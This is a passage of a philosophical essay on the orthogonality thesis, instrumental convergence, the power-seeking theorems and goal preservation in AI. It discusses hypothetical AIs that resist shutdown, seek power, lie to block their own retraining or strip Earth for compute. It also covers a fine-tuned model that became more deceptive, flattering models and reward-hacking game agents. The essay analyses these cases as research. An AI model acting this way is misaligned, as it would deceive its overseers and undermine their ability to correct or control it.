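One can test whether a dispute about "true intelligence" is only about words by asking both sides what the system would fail to do. If they agree that it could design a virus, conceal its plans and outwit the police, they disagree only about what to call it. The dispositional version of the thesis is about capability, so its truth does not depend on which word they choose. If one side predicts that the system would be worse at some of these tasks, they disagree about what it can do.

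The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed a hypothesis of this more substantial kind. As Dung reports it, learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically depend on each other, so removing a system's ethical responsiveness might seriously damage its general problem-solving. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. The results for fine-tuned models are some evidence against the hypothesis, since Gemma-4-31B became far more deceptive while its measured capability hardly changed. Railton could reply that these models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, and that a system that never acquired any ethical responsiveness would not have become so capable.

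### Whether smarter systems tend to behave better

Dung points out that Railton's hypothesis would make a moral superintelligence very likely but not inevitable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends a similar view in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks it would take some effort to separate intelligence and goals that much. He believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" rather than orthogonality.

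His main argument is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening people's empathy and helping to end slavery. He argues that if knowledge did not improve people's goals, it would be better to keep anyone with bad values ignorant. He also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis. In his account, the Allies won partly because their cause attracted the more intelligent and thoughtful people, while professors who became Nazis were mostly mediocre.

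Armstrong draws the opposite lesson from the history of science. His examples of brilliant people include the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, the amoral von Braun and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither he nor Aaronson has a representative sample. Several of the Allied scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish refugees, who had reason to oppose Hitler regardless of how intelligence affects values.

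Even a strong correlation among humans might not extend to machines. People who go to school already care about pain, fairness and what others think of them, and education may work by informing those concerns. Dung argues that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to increase a reward, the reward function seems to determine the system's final goal however skilled it is. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by moving endlessly in circles. Dung leaves open whether developers could use such arbitrary rewards to train a system with a wide range of complex real-world skills. If they could not, Aaronson would be partly right.

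Aaronson also doubts that powerful AIs will pursue a single goal, since one can describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful, as predicting the next token, as both or as neither. This is a reasonable objection to the paperclip maximiser as a forecast, but not to the dispositional version of the thesis, which doesn't require a single goal. A system with many goals would have to rank its options and weigh one aim against another, but this need not make it moral, since a burglar does the same when choosing a house.

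No possibility claim can refute Aaronson, because his view is about likelihood. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* notes that Armstrong's wording also reads more naturally as a claim about likelihood, though he probably didn't mean it that way. If 99 per cent of highly capable systems behaved well, Aaronson would be right about the tendency, and the other 1 per cent would still make the possibility claim true. Developers who released 1,000 such systems should expect about ten bad ones, and whether that was acceptable would depend on how much damage a single bad system could do. The correlations researchers have found across existing models don't clearly favour Aaronson and may not last.

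The dispositional version also blocks the step from intelligence to malevolence. Aaronson complains that he is being asked to fear an alien "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", and the thesis gives him no reason to. Anyone who claims that every sufficiently capable system must act badly has to rule out all capable, well-behaved systems. The oracle's builders could make the code reject any action the oracle expected to kill someone, without making the oracle's predictions worse. This doesn't show that most capable systems would be safe. Someone might argue that most would be dangerous because training is difficult, for instance, and the dispositional version doesn't refute that argument, just as it doesn't refute Aaronson's.

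### Good conduct without a benevolent motive

Benevolence means wishing others well, which may require more than good conduct. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) describes a talk in which Joshua Fox distinguished instrumental from axiomatic benevolence. An agent is instrumentally benevolent because others can monitor, punish and reward it, and Fox warned that humans might be unable to do this to a superintelligence. Axiomatic benevolence would have to come from the agent's own goals, and he argued that intelligence does not guarantee that either. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) also consider enduring benevolent dispositions as a separate route from intelligence to good behaviour.

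An agent that behaves well only because others can punish it will behave badly in some situations. But imagine a care robot that does what a kind and sensible nurse would do in every possible situation, even when nobody is watching and it could gain a lot by neglecting its patients. It works by predicting the nurse's next action and copying it. It has no concern for the patients, and if its developers had trained it on a cruel nurse, it would have copied the cruelty just as accurately.

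The robot is benevolent if benevolence is a matter of conduct, but not if it requires wanting the patients to be well for their own sake. The patients get the same care from the robot as from the nurse, though they might reasonably feel grateful only to the nurse. The motive matters more to a hospital that has tested the robot on only a few hundred cases. A nurse who cares about patients will probably try to help them in an emergency that nobody rehearsed, whereas a machine that has copied a nurse's habits might do anything. The motive is useful to the hospital as evidence of what the robot would do in other situations, but for this imaginary robot that is already settled.

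If benevolence required a motive, the step from intelligence to benevolence would also be too easy to block. Wanting someone's good for its own sake is a final goal, so no system without final goals could be benevolent, however well it treated people. A highly capable version of the care robot would then be a counterexample to the inference, although it would never harm anyone. People who ask whether a superintelligence would be benevolent mostly want to know how it would treat them.

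## What is lost without final goals

Writers on AI risk rarely rely on the orthogonality thesis alone. They usually add that an agent with almost any final goal will want resources, try to stay in operation, and protect its goal from change, and that knowing the goal helps people predict what the agent will do in untested situations. These claims all assume a final goal, so anyone who replaces goals with dispositions has to give them up or find other grounds for them.

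### Deriving instrumental convergence

Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has some final goal $g$.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, certain means, such as survival and resources, make it more likely that the agent will achieve $g$.
3. An intelligent agent tends to do what makes its goal more likely.
4. So intelligent agents with many different goals will tend to pursue those means.

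A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that calculates the digits of pi both need electricity, and neither can do its task if someone dismantles it.

The second step doesn't apply to a bare disposition profile. If someone switches off the model that praises bad poems, there will be less praise in the world, but the model isn't disposed to increase the amount of praise or to seek out poems. It is disposed to praise a poem when a user shows it one, and while it is off it no more fails at that than a glass in a cupboard fails to break. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The obvious account is that promoting a goal means making it more likely, but any account requires a goal to promote, and a disposition profile need not include one.

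The dispositional version of the orthogonality thesis allows profiles with or without a disposition to resist shutdown or hoard computing power, but it gives no way to infer these dispositions from the rest of the profile. Systems that complete long tasks are a partial exception, because they want the result in Soares's behavioural sense and may work to stay on until they have it. If high capability forced a system to rank outcomes, most of the derivation would hold again, but the coherence theorems don't show that it does.

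The loss is smaller than it looks, because the argument from instrumental convergence is weak even for agents that have final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents will seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the idea may not predict much, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals.

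Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the orthogonality thesis limits instrumental convergence. If intelligence can serve any goal, it can also serve goals that give an agent no use for extra resources or a longer life. For example, a system whose only goal is to translate one page in the next minute, on the computer it already has, gains nothing from securing electricity for next year. This is compatible with Bostrom's claim that convergence holds for a wide range of goals, but it leaves room for capable systems whose goals fall outside that range.

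Drexler also denies that every intelligent system is a goal-seeking agent in the relevant sense. He thinks that resource-gathering and similar behaviour can arise as a *tropism*, a built-in tendency like a plant's growth towards light, or because someone wanted it as a service. The dispositional version of the thesis covers tropisms, because they are dispositions. A tropism towards computing power could do a lot of damage with no will behind it, though it might be easier to block, since the system may not try to evade people who intervene.

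### Counting outcomes and counting policies

A small example shows where the pull towards staying in operation comes from. A system has to choose between "off" and "on". "Off" leads to one outcome, while "on" leads to a further choice among three others. Give each of the four outcomes a random utility, independent of the rest and from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so

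$$P(\text{the best outcome lies behind “on”})=\frac{3}{4}$$

An agent that always goes for the best outcome will therefore choose "on" three times out of four.

Counting policies gives a different answer. A deterministic policy specifies what the system does at the switch and which of the three outcomes it would pick if it were on. Three of the $2\times 3=6$ such policies choose "on", so a policy picked at random does so half the time. With 100 outcomes behind "on", the first figure rises to $100/101$, or about 99 per cent, but the share of policies that choose "on" is still half.

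The three "off" policies produce the same behaviour but differ as dispositions, in what the system would have done if it had stayed on. If we ignore that difference and count them as one plan, "on" again accounts for three of the four plans. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies an agent whose desires are random. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow says the agent has one of its biases because an early action that leaves more choices open appears in more contingency plans.

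The tendency to choose "on" therefore comes from choosing by outcome. An agent that ranks the outcomes has three chances of finding the best one behind "on" and one behind "off". For a system that reacts to the switch out of habit, "on" is one of two possible reactions, however many outcomes it leads to.

Neither count is a forecast about trained systems, partly because real outcomes don't have independent utilities. If the three outcomes behind "on" were so alike that they always had the same utility, the probability would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. Thorstad makes a similar point with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single shutdown state. An agent that enters Dreamland can move around in it but can never leave. If ten such states replaced "off", the best of the 13 outcomes would lie in Dreamland with probability $10/13$, or about 77 per cent, so most utility functions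 would favour going there.

If real agents would go to a Dreamland, developers could remove the danger by offering them one. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including whether it will avoid shutdown.

Training also does not assign utilities at random. Thorstad gives the value 1 to helping an old lady across the street, −100 to robbing her, −150 to blackmailing her and −500 to murdering her. There are 24 ways to distribute those four values among the four acts, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. That is the same 3/4 as before, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a 3/4 chance of growing up to be a criminal. Neither his upbringing nor a developer's choice of training data distributes values at random. Nor does anyone build a system by picking one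 of six policies at random.

Even when an agent's desires are random, its choices can be hard to predict. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance. An option that leads to many further choices is less predictable, so this bias works against the agent's bias towards keeping options open. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. Thorstad, citing Gallow, adds that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

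### Retargetable decision-makers

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version of the result in the on/off example. In many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. The theorem covers only optimal behaviour, and no trained system is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency doesn't depend on optimality. This result is the best available substitute for instrumental convergence in systems without final goals.

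They consider any decision procedure with a setting that someone can change, such as a utility function, a reward function or just a number. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a way of rearranging the setting that makes the procedure favour $B$ whenever it previously favoured $A$. If there are $n$ such rearrangements, and they always produce different settings, then among all the rearranged versions of a setting

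$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\}\;\ge\; n\times\#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}$$

In the on/off example, $A$ contains the one outcome behind "off" and $B$ contains the three behind "on". Suppose the four outcomes have the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Whenever "off" has the 4, swapping its utility with that of any of the other three outcomes makes the agent choose "on", so $n$ is 3. The agent chooses "on" under 18 of the 24 possible orders and "off" under the other 6.

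Turner and Tadepalli use a simplified Pac-Man game in which the player can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. An agent that maximises utility avoids the ghost under four of the six possible preference orderings of these outcomes. They also describe a procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1. It has no goal and compares no outcomes, yet it avoids the ghost at five of the six settings. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also tends to survive. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A "stubborn" procedure that heads for the ghost at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

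This replaces "most final goals" with "most settings". For a trained system, the setting could be the reward function that developers use in training. The system doesn't have to want the reward or anything else. Retargetability is a property of the training process, while the tendency to seek power belongs to the policies it produces.

The result depends heavily on what changing the setting redirects. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts above a ladder and has five actions, including climbing down. If a procedure takes whichever first action has the highest reward, at least four times as many settings favour another action as favour climbing down. Suppose instead that changing the setting redirects the player among later outcomes, such as which room it reaches, and that every action except climbing down is fatal. Most settings then favour climbing down, because it is the only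 way to reach most of the outcomes.

A disposition profile could come from either kind of process. If training mainly attaches habits to particular situations, the relevant count is of actions, and that count does not especially favor survival. Turner and Tadepalli consider this case less worrying but also less useful to developers, who usually want systems that can achieve a range of results.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also speculates that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, a reinforcement learning method from 2015, is too weak to get the player out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the rewards. A method that can explore three more rooms will keep the player in the first room only if the key there earns more than the sword outside, so swapping the two rewards sends the player out for the sword. If the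 speculation is right, methods that can reach more outcomes will also produce systems that keep their options open at a larger share of the methods' settings. Capability and disposition would then be correlated, but stubborn systems would still be possible.

Turner now opposes using these results as a forecast. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his two papers on power-seeking as proof. He shares Belrose and Pope's objection to counting and illustrates it with addition. Researchers trained a network on some of the possible four-digit addition problems. Of all the functions that get the training problems right, the share that also gets more than half of the unseen problems right is too small to compute with standard high-precision tools. Someone relying on counting would therefore expect the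 network to fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add.

Turner also says that thinking of reinforcement learning as a way to make reward maximisers led him to waste thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. He argues that in the methods developers actually use, the reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. The theorems are still valid, but to make a forecast from them, we would need to know which settings developers choose and what networks learn from those settings.

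Turner allowed for one important exception. A commenter asked about training powerful AIs for a very long time on tasks that reward results, until they learn to pursue particular outcomes in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since people who train for agency may well get it, though he did not think it would obviously lead to disaster. Such training would push a system towards choosing by outcome, which is what caused the pull towards "on".

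### Predicting behaviour in new situations

A goal is a short description of an agent that also covers cases nobody has tested. Suppose a game-playing agent faces 20 kinds of level, and in each kind it either collects spare keys or leaves them alone. Testers have watched it in 10 of them. Their observations fit $2^{10}=1{,}024$ disposition profiles, and a list of the 10 observed dispositions gives no reason to prefer any one profile. If the testers can assume that the agent wants either to open chests or to collect keys, at most two possibilities remain, and each predicts what the agent will do in the other 10 kinds of level.

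Those predictions can be wrong. Thorstad reports that researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys as well. In levels with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop wood as fast as possible where trees were abundant, and then caused deforestation in new environments. Predictions based on the intended goal would have been wrong in both cases. Still, testers can learn from a failed prediction that they had the wrong goal, whereas a bare list of past behaviour makes no prediction that could fail.

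One alternative to explaining a system's behaviour by its goals is to ask which behaviour its training reinforced. For example, a system steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points. Turner thinks this was probably because training had directly reinforced going in circles, rather than because the system had a goal of collecting points. If someone moved the points, a system with that goal would follow them, while one with a reinforced habit would keep circling the place where they used to be. The training history can therefore support a prediction without any mention of goals.

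This is much harder for a large language model. Its training reinforced billions of small steps, and researchers have to work out which features of those steps will matter in an unfamiliar situation. The approach helps them find the right question more often than it helps them answer it. Turner himself says that it is hard to predict how unknown future architectures will generalise to unknown tasks, and that a subfield of machine learning studies the problem.

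Character traits are another replacement for final goals. "Honest" and "reckless" are as short as most goals, and they extend to new cases, since an honest accountant will presumably be honest about a kind of tax that doesn't exist yet. The experiments on emergent misalignment give some evidence that traits predict behavior, but the models' bad habits were only loosely correlated, so a single trait such as "misaligned" leaves out a great deal.

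Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o illustrates the strengths and limits of this approach. He told the model to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up its research. The model refused, on the grounds that its purpose was to save lives and prevent suffering. Someone who took the stated goal literally would have expected it to agree, but the refusal was predictable if we think of GPT-4o as a generally decent assistant.

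Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable language models understand morality and instructions too well to repeat the mistakes of simple game-playing agents. But the conversation shows only what the model writes about an imaginary plan. It might act differently several hours into a difficult task, just as the sales model makes sales that it condemns.

### What holds a profile in place

An agent with a final goal has a reason to protect it, because it judges any change by that goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does. Bostrom includes this self-protection among the convergent means, and Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires even when they are random. There are exceptions, such as Miller and colleagues' AI that changes its utility function so that Alice will trust it, but even such an agent has a standard for deciding which changes to accept.

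A disposition does not in itself give a model a reason to resist being changed. The disposition to praise bad poems is not also a disposition to stop developers from training the model to be more candid. A profile could include both, but training would have to add the second separately. Fine-tuning easily changed some models' profiles, which is consistent with this. Developers may be glad that models don't resist such changes, because they can correct a profile, but anyone who steals a copy of the weights can change it just as easily.

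*After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient that draws on Aristotle and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, proposes a source of stability that doesn't depend on protecting a goal. It argues that rational people do not have final goals and that rational AIs shouldn't either. On this view, people's actions are rational because they fit into *practices*, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, standards for judging actions, and resources, which together keep the practice going and develop it.

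The essay's main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that mathematics that is good in one sense, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other senses, such as new theories and clearer explanations. It is therefore artificial to ask whether a mathematician values a proof for itself or as a means to later proofs. The mathematician tries to do excellent work, which also makes more excellent work possible. The Gradient calls this pattern "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone devoted to kindness will try to make the world kinder, but only by kind means.

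This can be made fairly precise. Let $x(a)$ be how kind, honest or mathematically excellent an action $a$ is, and let $X$ be the total for all the agent's later actions. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$V(a)=f\big(x(a)\big)+g\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid a]\big)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are both bounded and $g$ has the smaller range. To take honesty as an example, let $f$ run from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3. An AI knows that its developers are about to retrain it in a way that will make it less honest, and that it could prevent this with a lie. Telling the truth scores 10 now and, because of the retraining, only 1 for the future, which makes 11. The lie scores 0 now and at most 3 for the future, so the AI tells the truth. It will still make small sacrifices. A slightly less frank answer that scores 9 now and 3 for the future makes 12, and beats plain truth-telling.

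An AI that simply maximised its lifetime honesty would tell the lie. According to The Gradient, it might even violently remake the world so that nobody could ever modify it. The usual worry about goal preservation therefore applies even when the goal is a virtue.

The formula is a utility function, and the essay accepts that such agents can be described as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking function that mixes actions with their results. A mathematician also seems to pursue mathematics for its own sake, which is the ordinary meaning of a final goal. The essay rejects only goals that are target outcomes an agent can evaluate separately from the means of reaching them. This is still a substantial change, because Bostrom's derivation of convergence relies on that separation.

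According to the Gradient essay, such agents are stable because acting well produces more of the same. If honest actions tend to succeed and to create opportunities for further honesty, then learning and competition will reinforce honesty without anyone having to guard it. The essay contrasts this with a government that sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and increases its funding whenever the police report finding an enemy. The force may grow until it distorts the government's aims. An AI faces a similar danger if it creates or strengthens parts of itself that serve its goal at first but gradually take over. A government that promotes democracy democratically would never have set up this force, because the standard of acting democratically applies to the police too.

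The argument depends on several conditions, which concern the training as well as the practice. One is that rewarding some honest actions makes the system more honest in new situations. Another is that acting well now helps the system act well later. Otherwise, it would do better to seek general power first and practise its virtue afterwards. For example, someone who wants to be a great actor could become president of the United States and then get work with the best directors, but starting in a regional theatre can also work, because each good performance brings skills, a reputation and better parts. The essay supports these conditions with examples like this one rather than experiments, so its case for stability remains a plausible conjecture.

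The same mechanism could stabilise bad dispositions. A flattering model gets high ratings, and if its developers train on those ratings, successful flattery will produce more flattery. The Gradient also requires a real practice to promote other things that people have reason to value, which flattery may not do. That failure would make flattery less worthwhile without making it less persistent.

The Gradient essay acknowledges that it is unclear where a practice ends. A mathematician working on a proof is doing mathematics, but it is less clear whether picking up a pen, taking the bus to the office or buying amphetamines also counts. The same question arises for an AI mathematician when it opens a programming tool, searches for new papers or, at the extreme, "harvests Earth for compute". The essay argues that mathematics probably has natural boundaries that exclude the last of these, but calls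 the prospects "good, but not simple". Every practice depends on supporting work that isn't part of it, such as building offices and finding money.

Supporting work, such as couples' therapy, can also be a practice with its own standards. But a therapist's standards concern the couple and might not protect anyone else. In the essay's example, an AI therapist takes good care of a marriage on Mars while stripping Earth for the computing power to do it better. The essay's solution is for an AI to also have practices that apply to everything it does, such as acting kindly, honestly and respectfully. On this account, the rest of the AI's profile protects Earth. Without kindness or something like it, an AI devoted to mathematics or to one marriage could still have reason to use the planet for its work.
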